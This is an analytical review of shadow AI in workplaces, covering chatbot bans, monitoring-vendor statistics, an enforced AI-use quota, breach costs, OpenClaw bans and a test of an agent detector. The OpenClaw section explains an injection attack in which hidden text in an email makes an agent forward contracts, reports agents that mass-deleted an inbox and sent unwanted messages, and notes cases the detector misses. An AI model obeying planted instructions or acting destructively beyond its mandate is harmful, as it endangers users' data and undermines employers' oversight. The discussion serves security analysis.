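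Bello and Hastings tested their assumptions by varying α from 0.15 to 0.40 and trying different weights in the score. The starting gap ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, but the order of the levels never changed. This test could not have overturned the finding about bans, since no value of α makes T greater than zero at Level 1. They acknowledge that the model's structure guarantees the direction of the trend, and they call the model directional rather than empirical. Yet in the abstract they describe the weakness of prohibition as "demonstrated" by the model's results.

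The model also gives the same result for an enforced ban and an approved platform with the same controls. Suppose one employer bans chatbots and enforces the ban with web filtering, data loss prevention and a scan for sensitive files. Another has the same three controls but also offers an approved workflow and trains its staff. Both have T = 3/7 and a gap of 0.47. Bello and Hastings reasonably left approved workflows and training out of the calculation because they had no defensible way to quantify their effects.

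In their discussion they explain the result differently, arguing that prohibition fails because it does not address why people turn to personal AI tools. This may well be true, but it doesn't come from the model. They support it with cases in which several organisations responded to an incident with a ban, but a ban that follows an incident can't have caused it. Samsung's three known disclosures happened after the company had lifted a ban, which fits poorly with the claim that bans achieve little. The five people who used AI in secret are better evidence for that claim, though they are few.

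### Why workers hide useful discoveries

Bello and Hastings claim that a ban without a usable alternative tends to push experimentation into hiding, citing, among other work, *Managing generative AI in firms: The theory of shadow user innovation*, a 2024 working paper by Waters-Lynch, Allen, Potts and Berg. User innovation is an older idea in business research that people who use a product often improve it before the manufacturer does, because they know exactly what they need. Generative AI gives this role to ordinary employees, since chatbots come without instructions for any particular job and the person who does the job is best placed to find out what they can do there. The innovation is "shadow" because employees have reasons not to tell their employers about it.

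Suppose an analyst finds a way to produce a weekly report with a chatbot in one hour instead of five. If she keeps quiet, she has four free hours, or can use them to outperform her colleagues. If she tells her manager, he may give her four more hours of work, teach the method to her rivals or wonder whether the team needs so many analysts. A ban adds the danger of punishment. She has an incentive to speak up only if

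reward for telling > value of the advantage she gives up + (chance of punishment × its cost)

Under a strict ban, the reward is often zero and the last term is large, so she says nothing. The employer then does not learn that customer data is going to a chatbot or that the report takes an hour. Nobody else checks the method either, so if the chatbot sometimes invents a figure, the mistake will continue until someone notices it in the report.

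Offering an approved tool removes much of the punishment for using AI, but an analyst would still give up her advantage by disclosing her use. If the tool keeps a log, it may also reveal how little time the report takes. She might therefore prefer her personal account even though she has permission to use AI. The theory predicts some secret use after an employer opens an approved platform, particularly where staff expect to lose from being found more productive. An employer could test this by promising only some teams that it won't raise their targets for a year, then comparing how much AI use each group reports.

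The theory explains a motive but doesn't measure it. Bello and Hastings report survey evidence that most workers use unapproved AI tools despite knowing the policy, but the evidence doesn't distinguish workers protecting an advantage from those who are embarrassed or in a hurry. Some of the methods workers hide may also be less useful than they believe, because they never have to show that the methods save time.

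Cha and colleagues found another reason people hide their AI use. Two participants valued AI partly because it helped them avoid revealing that they were blind. One had lost contracts after clients learned he was blind, and a promise about targets would not persuade him to describe how he works.

Managers may also help conceal AI use. One participant, who sometimes supervised other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to it a few times, as long as people used it responsibly and it seemed to improve their work. The manager had found a method worth sharing but could not recommend it openly without admitting that the team had broken the rule.

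## Company AI accounts alongside personal ones

An employer that buys ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini Enterprise gives staff a managed version of a product that many of them already use privately. Security software on a company laptop can often detect whether an employee is using her company or personal account. Monitoring companies have published counts of both types of account use side by side, which nobody did for the early chatbot bans, but they can't count use on private phones.

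### The move to managed accounts

In the year to October 2025, the share of AI users at Netskope's customers who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%. The share who used accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. Some people used both, 4% at the start of the year and 9% at the end. When Netskope reported again in July 2026, it divided people into three separate groups: 56% used only managed apps, 14% used both kinds and 30% used only personal ones. Rearranging the earlier figures in the same way gives:

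| Share of AI users | October 2024 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed only | 21% | 53% | 56% |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Personal only | 74% | 38% | 30% |
| Any personal use | 78% | 47% | 44% |

The last column of the table isn't directly comparable with the other two. According to the earlier report, 15% of staff at the average organisation used AI monthly in October 2025. The July 2026 report gives a higher figure for mid-2025, with 34% of staff at the median organisation already using AI weekly. Anyone who uses an app weekly also uses it monthly, so the weekly figure could not be higher if both reports counted the same apps at the same companies. Netskope says only that the later data come from a subset of its customers. The fall from 47% to 44% is too small to interpret given this difference in the data.

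In Netskope's July report, the shift to managed accounts stopped around March 2026 and has since reversed slightly. Netskope concludes that shadow AI "is here to stay" and that employers have chosen to put controls around personal apps instead of moving everyone off them. Four months is a short time on which to base the first claim, and Netskope offers no evidence of employers' intentions to support the second.

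### More people on personal accounts

A firm with 1,000 employees that matched Netskope's average organisation would have had 150 monthly users of AI apps (15%) in October 2025. Netskope found that the number of users had tripled in a year, so the firm would have had 50 a year earlier. The number of people with personal accounts would then have risen from 39 (78% of 50) to about 71 (47% of 150), a factor of 1.8. In the formula for expected harm, u fell by a factor of 1.66 while N tripled. Netskope's measurements are therefore close to the invented example of large growth, in which the unapproved share halved and the number of unmonitored users still rose.

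The calculation combines figures that may not be measured the same way. Netskope says that users tripled in the average organisation, but its chart plots the median. It doesn't say whether the 78% and 47% are shares of all users across its customers, which would give large companies more weight, or averages of each company's share. If large companies supplied most of the users and grew more slowly, the number of people on personal accounts grew to less than 1.8 times its earlier level. It fell only if the total number of users grew by less than 66%, which seems unlikely if users tripled at the typical customer.

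The shares also don't show that anybody switched. In the example firm, the number of people using only personal accounts rises from 37 to 57, and the number using only managed ones rises from about 10 to 80. All 37 of the original personal users could have kept using only personal accounts, with newcomers accounting for the increase in both groups. Or most of the 37 could have moved to company accounts while newcomers took their place. Netskope could find out by following the same logins from year to year, but it reports only totals.

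Company accounts may still have reduced personal use by reaching new users before they opened accounts of their own. If the 150 users had split as they did in 2024, 117 of them would have used personal accounts instead of 71. However, some of the new users probably would not have used AI at all if their employer had not given them an account.

The figure most favourable to company accounts is the share of their users who also use personal ones. In October 2025, 9 of every 62 people using managed accounts also used a personal app, or about 15%. In July 2026, it was 14 of every 70, or 20%. In both months, at least four in five people with a managed account did not use a personal one anywhere that Netskope's software could see.

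Netskope also counts violations of its customers' data rules, such as pasting source code into a service the employer hasn't approved. These doubled in the year to October 2025, to 223 a month in the average organisation, while prompts grew sixfold. Violations per prompt therefore fell by about two-thirds. The July report has a similar pattern: weekly violations rose from 44 to 69 and weekly prompts from 1,498 to 4,731, which halves the rate. (These counts leave out the sensitive data that connected AI systems return to people not entitled to see it, a smaller but faster-growing problem.)

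The violation rate may have fallen because managed accounts made use safer, but there are other possible causes. Moving an engineer to an approved account can turn a violation into permitted work without changing what she pastes, as probably happened at Samsung. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data rules for AI apps in 2025, so Netskope's software had no violations to detect there. Netskope thinks its count understates the growth in exposure.

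### Work on personal accounts and private use of company ones

Netskope counts anyone who opens a personal app, whether for work or for personal use. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) tries to separate the two. Over seven weeks to April 2026, the company's software monitored AI conversations in the browser, and a language model sorted 1.9 million minutes of them into business, personal and ambiguous use. Work made up 64.5% of the activity on personal accounts, ranging from 40.5% on the free version of Gemini to 80.2% on the free version of Copilot.

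This does not mean that 64.5% of work with AI happens on personal accounts. Harmonic Security doesn't publish that share, but its other figures allow a rough estimate:

- Of every 100 minutes of AI use, 13.3 were personal. Consumer plans, free and paid, hosted 45.4% of those, or about 6 minutes.
- If the 35.5% of consumer-plan time that was not work was all personal, those 6 minutes imply about 17 minutes on consumer plans in total, of which 11 were work.
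- Work took up 74.6 of the 100 minutes, so consumer plans hosted about 15% of it.

If Harmonic Security included ambiguous time when it calculated the 64.5%, the estimate rises to about 22%. Either way, employees at these companies seem to have done most of their AI work on company accounts, which the article's title does not suggest.

Enterprise plans also hosted 45.6% of all personal use, which is again only about 6 minutes in every 100. An employee who plans a holiday on a company account puts no company data at risk, but she gives her employer a record of her private life. Her use also adds to the count of managed users without replacing any shadow AI.

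Harmonic Security doesn't report who had a licence, so its data can't show whether people had company accounts and ignored them, as the title implies. Legal staff accounted for 32.3% of the time on enterprise plans and barely appeared on free accounts. Sales and marketing staff accounted for 28.6% of the time on free accounts but only 10.1% on enterprise plans. The salespeople may have disliked the company tool. But if the company bought licences for its lawyers and not for its sales team, the salespeople had no company account to use, and more licences might well move them off free accounts.

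LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) counts conversations instead of people or minutes, and attributes 47% of them to personal identities. Of the conversations through a corporate login, 14% ran on a personal licence, as happens, for example, when an employee registers for the free version of ChatGPT with her work email address. She may believe she is using a company account, but her employer has no control over what the provider stores. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside a company licence.

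The split between corporate and personal accounts varies greatly by product. Corporate logins accounted for 91% of conversations on Microsoft 365 Copilot and 98% on Gemini Enterprise, while personal logins accounted for 62% on ChatGPT and 61% on Claude. ChatGPT alone accounted for 55% of all conversations. Many people with Copilot at work seem to also use ChatGPT through personal accounts, but LayerX doesn't report which products each employer provided.

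Claude's rapid growth during 2026 may help to explain why the shift to managed accounts that Netskope recorded has stalled. In June, Claude passed Copilot and Gemini in Netskope's count of organisations using each product. If staff take up a popular product before their employer buys accounts on it, use of personal accounts will rise each time the favourite changes. An employer that wants to prevent this has to keep buying new products or persuade staff that the old one is good enough.

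LayerX's figures on sensitive data give a rough test of whether managed use is safer per conversation. Its software found such data less often on Microsoft 365 Copilot (3.7% of conversations) than on the consumer version of Copilot (8.3%), but more often on Gemini Enterprise (6.1%) than on Gemini (4.5%). Even a consistent difference would be hard to interpret, because an employer may want staff to put sensitive work into the managed account, and a high rate there can then mean that the policy is working.

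The three companies measure different things, and their customers may differ just as much.

| Source | Unit | Finding on personal accounts | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | People | 44% of AI users used a personal app in July 2026 | How much each person used it, and whether for work |
| Harmonic Security | Minutes | 64.5% of the activity on them was work | Desktop apps, programming tools and unmonitored phones |
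| LayerX | Conversations | They hosted 47% of all conversations | Whether a conversation was for work |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing a share of conversations with a share of time. Harmonic Security found that the average task took 7.1 minutes in ChatGPT Enterprise and 4.8 minutes in the free version. If LayerX's conversations lasted as long, its 47% would take up about 37% of the time, still well above the 17% to 26% that Harmonic Security's figures imply. The rest may come from differences in whom the two companies monitor. LayerX found that 18% of employees used AI weekly, compared with 59% at Netskope's median customer in July 2026. Harmonic Security's daily totals imply a sample of only about 19 organisations, and LayerX gives neither a sample size nor dates.

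All three sell software that detects or controls unapproved AI, so they benefit when the problem looks large and hard to see without help. LayerX states in a heading that most enterprise AI use happens through personal accounts, but the figure directly below it is 47%. Harmonic Security says it learned each account's plan from the providers' reporting systems for enterprise customers, which probably do not list employees' private subscriptions.

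### What workers report

Surveys, unlike monitoring software, can cover private phones and home computers. Lawrence's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports a survey of 1,000 American office workers by the polling company Censuswide and IBM. Eighty per cent used AI in their jobs, but only 22% relied entirely on tools from their employer. If both are shares of everyone surveyed, nearly three-quarters of AI users relied at least partly on other tools, compared with Netskope's 44%.

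Private phones could account for some of this gap, as could employers that provided no AI tools, since Lawrence does not say how many respondents had an approved one. The survey also included only people familiar with AI tools, which raises the number of users. Its most useful result for an employer is probably that nearly 40% preferred outside tools for their better features. Among workers aged 18 to 24, 35% said they were likely to use only personal apps, against 14% of everyone else. Lawrence, IBM's general manager for the Americas, concludes that employers should invest in enterprise AI tools, which IBM sells.

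Some employees don't know their company's AI policy, so they can't deliberately choose the approved account. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, interviewed staff at one software company between July and September 2026. Of the 65 people he asked about the company's AI policy, 41 knew of none, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and 6 said they knew and followed it. Frequent users were only slightly better informed: 31 of the 36 knew of no policy or were unclear about its details.

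None of the three possible answers fit someone who knew the policy and broke it. They had to claim either compliance or confusion, and confusion is easier to admit to a colleague on a video call. The figures may therefore overstate ignorance of the policy. They come from people at a single company who were available and willing to talk, but the result resembles the one from the Dutch professional services firm, where 17 of 32 interviewees didn't know the policy on outside software. Announcing an approved account takes little effort, and a company that doesn't announce one will learn little from low take-up.

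### A company assistant that few people tried

Counts and surveys can't isolate the effect of a company account, because the organisations that provide one differ in other ways from those that don't. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a causal test by studying a large Chinese medical-device company that changed its rules in some branches before others.

On 1 March 2025 the company opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, including sales, research and administrative staff. It ran on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the firm had adapted using its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Only 14.8% of staff tried it in the first month.

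The company then made use compulsory. From 31 March, everyone had to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who fell short received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. By the end of June, only 59.1% of staff had used the assistant at least once.

The assistant stored the text and time of every query, so Gong and colleagues could see how people met the target. Among employees who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries clustered in the last days of the month, and 31% of all queries either repeated one of the employee's own earlier queries word for word or were unrelated to work.

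In July headquarters cut the target to 100, but announced this in a memo instead of a formal notice. Nineteen branches adopted it at once, some waited, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the effect:

Y(i, j, t) = α(i) + λ(t) + β × L(j, t) + ε(i, j, t)

Y is the number of queries that employee i in branch j submitted in month t. α(i) is that employee's usual level, λ(t) is whatever changed for the whole company that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. L equals 1 if the branch had adopted the lower target and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the lower target.

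Queries fell by an estimated 28.7 per employee per month (β), or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of these. Useful queries fell by 2.7, which could be due to chance, though the margin of error also allows a fall of up to about 12. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 sales staff, with a margin of error from about 1% to 13%. This result is less certain than the one on queries because the sales staff worked in only eight branches.

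The method assumes that all branches would have followed the same trend without the change. Their trends were similar beforehand, and neither their staff nor their earlier AI use predicted when they switched. But each branch in effect chose its own date, and a manager who quickly relaxed an unpopular target may have made other improvements at the same time.

Gong and colleagues had records only from the company's own assistant, so they couldn't tell whether anyone stopped using a public chatbot. Staff who didn't use the assistant in March may have had no use for AI, or may already have preferred another tool. The same method could measure substitution if the company also counted visits to public chatbots before and after each branch introduced the in-house tool.

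The study gives a reason to distrust counts of managed use. Suppose an employee fills her quota with idle questions and does her real work in a private chatbot. If she opens the chatbot on her company laptop, Netskope's software would count her as using both kinds of account. If she uses her phone, it would count her among managed-only users, the group that an approved platform is supposed to enlarge.

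Employees at the company had reason to use the logged AI more because management penalised low use. In the labour-marketplace experiment described earlier, monitored workers relied less on AI. In both settings, people adjusted what the evaluator saw. When an employer introduces a logged chatbot, staff may use it more or less, depending on whether they have more to fear from using it too little or from seeming to need it. Neither study tracked workers' use of other accounts, so it remains unknown how many people return to personal accounts to avoid being logged.

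### What IBM's breach costs can show

Even a reliable count of people using personal accounts would not measure harm. The figure employers hear most often comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches, for which the research firm Ponemon Institute interviews people at organisations that have had one. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, the highest so far. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million, and the share of organisations reporting such incidents rose from 20% to 43% in a year, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

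The difference of $400,000 understates the gap, because the overall average includes the shadow AI breaches. If they made up 43% of the total, the remaining breaches averaged about $4.69 million, or $700,000 less. The same sum on the figures in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives a gap of about $240,000. (The $670,000 mentioned earlier compares organisations with high and low levels of shadow AI.)

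None of these gaps measures what shadow AI costs. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) sets out the method's limits: the researchers choose organisations by judgement, draw a new sample each year, extrapolate the costs and examine each cost factor in isolation. IBM also sells security products that the findings favour. Because the factors are examined separately, any feature that goes along with shadow AI can produce the gap. For example, a company with many departments and scattered data probably has more unapproved tools and pays more to clean up after a breach.

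In IBM's 2025 list of cost factors, shadow AI was associated with breaches that cost about $200,000 more than average, and the adoption of AI tools in general with breaches that cost about $194,000 more. Because these figures are so close, the extra cost may have little to do with whether anyone approved the tool. It may come from using AI, or from being the kind of organisation that adopts it early.

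Causation could also run the other way. Investigators search laptops and browser histories for longer after a serious, expensive breach, so they may find unapproved chatbots that they would have missed after a cheaper one. The rise from 20% to 43% is uncertain for the same reason, although more routine searching doesn't obviously explain it, since the share of organisations that reported regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%.

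IBM's data also allow a rough comparison between shadow AI and approved AI. In 2025, breaches that began with an attack on an organisation's own AI models or applications cost $4.46 million on average, only 4% less than those involving shadow AI. In the 2026 figures that Emerging Europe reports, some attacks on AI models cost more than the shadow AI average. Attacks that extracted a model's training data cost $6.07 million, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, cost $5.89 million. Breaches through connected apps and plug-ins cost less, at $4.37 million.

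These are costs per breach, while r_out and r_in in the formula are expected costs per unit of use. To convert one to the other, an employer would need to know how often breaches happen on each kind of account, which IBM can't provide because it studies only organisations that had a breach. If approved systems hold more data and attract more attackers, they could do more harm per user than personal accounts, even though each breach costs slightly less.

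## OpenClaw, a personal agent that employers banned or isolated

OpenClaw, a free AI agent that became popular in January 2026, carries out tasks on the user's computer by itself, whereas someone who uses a personal chatbot account still decides what to do with each answer. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a commercial agent that works with a user's files, came out the same month, so few employers are likely to have had an approved equivalent ready. Many began by banning OpenClaw.

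### What OpenClaw is and what it can reach

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published the program on GitHub in November 2025. He first called it WhatsApp Relay, then Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January. OpenAI hired him in February and promised to keep the program open source and support it through a foundation, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and links the user's chat apps to a language model. Suppose a project manager sends it a WhatsApp message: "Move this afternoon's meetings to Thursday and tell everyone." OpenClaw passes the message to a model such as Claude, which chooses to open the calendar. OpenClaw opens it and returns the contents, and the model then chooses which meetings to move and what to write. Her colleagues receive emails from her address. Her employer's calendar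 and mail servers record this as her ordinary use, and her instruction went through a private chat.

OpenClaw also acts without waiting for a new message. *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, an article by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes an assistant that sends morning briefings, watches inboxes and drafts replies. It keeps a long-term memory of the user's projects and habits. Add-ons called skills let it run commands, organise files and fill in web forms, and some users reported that the agent wrote its own skills when it lacked one. Many enthusiasts bought a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, so that the agent could run day and night.

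Security specialists worry about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, which one researcher called a "lethal trifecta." An attacker could email the project manager white text on a white background that tells the agent to forward her contracts. She would not notice the text, but the agent would read it with the rest of her inbox. If it treated the text as an instruction, it could send the contracts without anyone breaking into her computer.

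An agent can do damage without an attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, was trying out OpenClaw in late February when it began mass-deleting messages from her inbox. Another user gave it access to iMessage, and it sent hundreds of unwanted messages.

The program spread quickly after a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January. *Agents Unleashed* reports 2 million visitors within a few days and "millions of installations". These figures are hard to reconcile unless nearly every visitor installed it, or many people installed it several times or got it elsewhere. In China, large cloud companies offered their own versions. Fortune (2026) reported that on a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers installed the program on the laptops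 of students, retirees and office workers.

### Bans in South Korea, the United States and China

The South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told staff in early February that they could not use OpenClaw at work. Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*, called this the first ban on a particular AI tool that Korean companies had formally announced since the restrictions on DeepSeek a year earlier. Kakao's rule covered its internal network and work devices, so an employee could still run OpenClaw on a home computer and, unless other controls prevented it, connect that computer to work accounts.

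According to Digital Today, Kakao later connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its public platform for MCP servers, which offers about 200 outside servers as well as Kakao's own calendar, maps and messaging. Kakao's customers could then use an agent that its staff could not. The two decisions are compatible, because customers risk their own data while staff would risk the company's, but employees might take the ban less seriously.

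After banning OpenClaw, Naver gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to its whole engineering organisation of thousands of people, Anthropic announced. Claude Code may replace OpenClaw for writing and testing code, but it is less obviously a replacement for an assistant that handles a person's email and calendar. Anthropic described the aim as diversifying Naver's coding tools, not reducing shadow AI.

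In the United States, Meta banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The ban could not protect Meta from agents it ran itself, one of which contributed to a security incident in March.

Chinese state bodies issued the widest range of rules. In March, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, says some notices also covered personal phones on the company's network. One person said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval. One person told Reuters that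 regulators had told staff at state enterprises not to deploy it, in some cases even on personal devices. Another said their agency had only advised against installing it.

Several agencies also told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The agencies could have used these reports to count how many staff had used OpenClaw before the rule, although employees who expect trouble have a reason to delete the program and say nothing. The UK's cyber security agency recommends avoiding blame for this reason.

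Local governments in China were promoting the software at the same time. Some offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on it. A research centre under Shenzhen's health commission held a training session for thousands of people, and the city's Futian district had used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants. A state employee could reasonably have concluded that the authorities objected only to unapproved copies, or simply have been confused.

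An employer that lets staff run only software on an approved list needs no special rule for OpenClaw, because its computers already block everything else. Such employers had no new ban to announce, so news reports of bans probably understate how many blocked it. If the list permits Python for data analysts, however, it also permits an agent written in Python, unless the employer controls scripts as well. A list enforced on company laptops also has no effect on a Mac mini at home.

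### Separate machines and safer versions

Some companies let people experiment with OpenClaw in low-risk settings. Jan-Joost den Brinker, a chief technology officer, bought a machine disconnected from company systems so that staff could try it. Massive, which sells web services, tested OpenClaw on isolated cloud machines and then released a product that lets its agents use those services. Researchers at Valere advised limiting access to specific users and protecting the control panel with a password, and the company gave a team 60 days to investigate safeguards.

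Isolating the machine confines damage to that machine but does not protect accounts the agent can reach. If Yue had run OpenClaw on a spare computer and connected the same inbox, the agent could have deleted the same messages. Forrester therefore recommends using separate accounts with restricted permissions as well as separate devices, and requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes data or sends external email.

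These restrictions remove much of the agent's appeal at work. Forrester's analyst saw no need for OpenClaw at home but could think of dozens of uses at work, starting with meeting requests, unread Teams messages and a postponed analysis in Excel. All of them need company data. Running the agent on a machine without that data is a good way to learn how it behaves, and it may satisfy people who are merely curious. But it does little for employees who want their inboxes sorted, and they are the most likely to install their own copies.

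Vendors tried to offer OpenClaw's useful access with more protection. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* lists several products from March 2026. Nvidia released NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure and reliable. Anthropic added Dispatch, which lets people start Claude Cowork tasks from a phone, and Perplexity offered a business version of its own agent. One enthusiast estimated that Dispatch did 90% of what OpenClaw did and was "90% more secure". The percentages are figurative, but staff may not switch to Dispatch if it lacks the part of OpenClaw they want.

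Genspark, a start-up in Palo Alto, ran the agent on a virtual computer in the cloud, which the user can reset or destroy if it picks up malware. A reset cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. The Information reported a price of $80 or $140 a month, which is about $1 million to $1.7 million a year for 1,000 employees. The original agent is free to download, and its users pay only for the model.

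The OpenClaw project announced its own version for employers on 29 September. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) explains that organisations wanted a stronger common standard for security and governance, and that most IT departments banned such agents by default in the meantime. The enterprise version puts hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, runs agents in isolation, sets detailed permissions and uses language models to review what agents do. Lin considered it ready for internal pilots, and a full release was planned for later in the year. Red Hat and OpenAI were already piloting it.

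An approved agent may be given broad access. In OpenAI's pilot, the internal agent, Androidclaw, has access to code, logs and the team's context. An OpenAI engineer described it tracing a vague complaint about a glitch, writing a fix, publishing it with video evidence and merging it into the product. A copy of OpenClaw on one employee's laptop would normally have only that employee's rights. In the formula for expected harm, the enterprise controls lower r_in, but the extra access raises it. Lin gives no incident figures from either pilot.

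### Signs of what the bans achieved

Reports of OpenClaw's growth and removal don't include counts. Digital Watch reported in *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* that use kept growing despite the warnings, and Asia Business Daily described rising use in Korea as company bans spread. National growth is weak evidence about use at Naver or Kakao, whose staff are a tiny part of the country. Use inside those companies could have fallen to zero while students and hobbyists drove up the total.

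In China, people began selling services to remove OpenClaw on resale sites, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). Others had already been charging to install it. So some users lacked the skill to install or remove the agent, and probably also to limit its permissions. Those who wanted it removed may have been state employees obeying a notice, or consumers who had read about the dangers.

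Lin's statement that most IT departments ban agents rests on what organisations told the project, which was promoting an alternative to bans. Even if the statement is right, it describes policy and doesn't show how many people in those organisations run OpenClaw anyway.

Employers could measure OpenClaw use on company laptops before and after a ban, but, as with file sharing, they would miss use on private computers. Forrester suggests one indirect sign, a sudden rise in requests to buy Mac minis, though this would reveal only employees who ask the company to pay.

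### How unapproved agents could multiply

Counting installations would still miss what the agents leave behind. OpenClaw can write a script or a new skill, and that item may keep working after its owner has lost interest in the agent. Canale and Soulis, whose equation for this process appeared in the opening section, offer a worked case. The equation is

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
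|---|---|---|
| X(t) | Unapproved scripts, automations, MCP servers and similar items in month t | Calculated |
| A(t) | Employees who use unapproved agents in month t | Rises towards the whole staff |
| ρ | Items that each of those employees' agents creates a month | 0.5 |
| δ | Share of items that disappear each month, because the employer removes them or people abandon them | 0.05 or 0.15 |
| φ | Share of items that are themselves agentic, such as an automation that calls a model | Only the product σφ matters: 0.10 |
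| σ | New items that each agentic item creates a month without a person | As above |

Take a company in which 100 employees all use unapproved agents, and suppose it already has 1,000 items. With δ at 0.15, 150 items disappear each month. Agentic items create 100 new ones and employees' agents create 50, so the total stays at 1,000, or ten per employee. A smaller stock would grow towards that level and a larger one would shrink towards it. In general, the stock settles at

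X = ρA / (δ − σφ)

as long as δ is larger than σφ. Here that is 0.5 × 100 / 0.05 = 1,000.

If the company removes fewer items and δ is 0.05, only 50 items disappear in the month, while 150 appear. The stock no longer settles at any level. Each month it grows by 5%, plus another 50 items that employees add. As the stock grows, those 50 matter less and its growth rate approaches 5% a month, at which it doubles about every 14 months.

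An approved alternative lowers A by giving people a reason to stop using their own agents. If it halves A when δ is 0.15, the employees' agents add 25 items a month instead of 50, and the stock settles at 500. The fall takes time, because the gap closes by only 5% a month. If A halves when δ is 0.05, the stock keeps growing, and its rate still approaches 5%. Applying the equation for two years to the company with 1,000 items gives:

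| Employees still using unapproved agents | Items after two years, δ = 0.15 | Items after two years, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5,450 |
| 50 | 650 | 4,340 |
| 0 | 290 | 3,230 |

In the bottom right cell, the number of unapproved items has more than tripled even though every employee has moved to the approved platform. An employer that opened a platform before any items existed would do better, because halving A from the start halves the stock at every later date, even with δ at 0.05. But the smaller stock eventually follows the same curve about 14 months behind.

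Under the equation, a ban could also backfire. Suppose it halves the number of users but the rest hide their agents, so the company finds fewer items and δ falls from 0.15 to 0.05. After two years it has 4,340 items instead of 1,000. The drop in δ may be smaller in practice, because people abandon tools with or without a ban.

Besides approved alternatives, Canale and Soulis point to controls on which programs and MCP servers can run, which lower ρ and σ, and rules on automations, which lower φ. Deliberate removal raises δ, but only for items the employer has found.

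These numbers are illustrative, because there is no known measurement of σ, and Canale and Soulis do not argue that any organisation is above the threshold today. They cite a study in which tools that change something, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use in little more than a year. This is evidence that agents act more, but not that the things they create go on to create others. OpenClaw's self-written skills are not evidence of this either, because a skill does nothing until the agent uses it. The equation is also linear, so it leaves out limits that would slow real growth, such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating.

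Two other simplifications in the model matter for approved platforms. It counts a script as gone once people abandon it, although the script may still hold a working password. It also leaves out anything that approved agents create. If an approved agent writes an automation that nobody registers, the employer has one more unmonitored program, and moving staff to the platform would increase the number of unmonitored programs it was meant to reduce.

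An employer could estimate σ on a machine like den Brinker's by leaving a set of agentic automations running for a month without instructions and counting the new scripts and scheduled tasks. If the estimate were near zero, there would be no reason to expect exponential growth. The total could still become large, but A would then determine its size.

### A test of finding agents on a laptop

To find such agents, Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that scans a laptop every hour. It looks for any program that both connects to an AI service and has started a command shell. It also reads settings, lists of installed software and traces of recent use, but not prompts or file contents.

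Both parts are necessary because agents behave much like ordinary developers' tools. Suppose a script contacts a model every few seconds and runs commands. If it contacted a public library of software packages instead, it would be a normal automation with the same pattern of activity. Canale and Soulis call such a program the agent's "behavioural twin". A detector that ignores which service a program contacts must flag both or neither.

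The test ran 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads on one workstation, five times. The agents, written in three programming languages, kept connections open to AI services or local models, and most also kept a command shell open. The ordinary workloads included three behavioural twins and five routine development jobs, such as downloading and building software. For comparison, the same runs included a detector limited to product names and two simple rules based on behaviour. The table counts what each detector flagged in most of the five runs.

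| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads wrongly flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known products | 0 | 0 |
| Script or similar program with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The product-name detector missed the synthetic agents because none of them was a product, but it did recognise commercial tools on the same computer. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and also an ordinary software installation. They missed an agent that used a model running on the laptop and another that controlled a browser without a shell.

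Agent Detector's score is less reliable than it looks. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it missed one of those two agents in every run. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test, so some of the cases no longer tested it fairly. Even without that problem, zero false alarms among nine workloads is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

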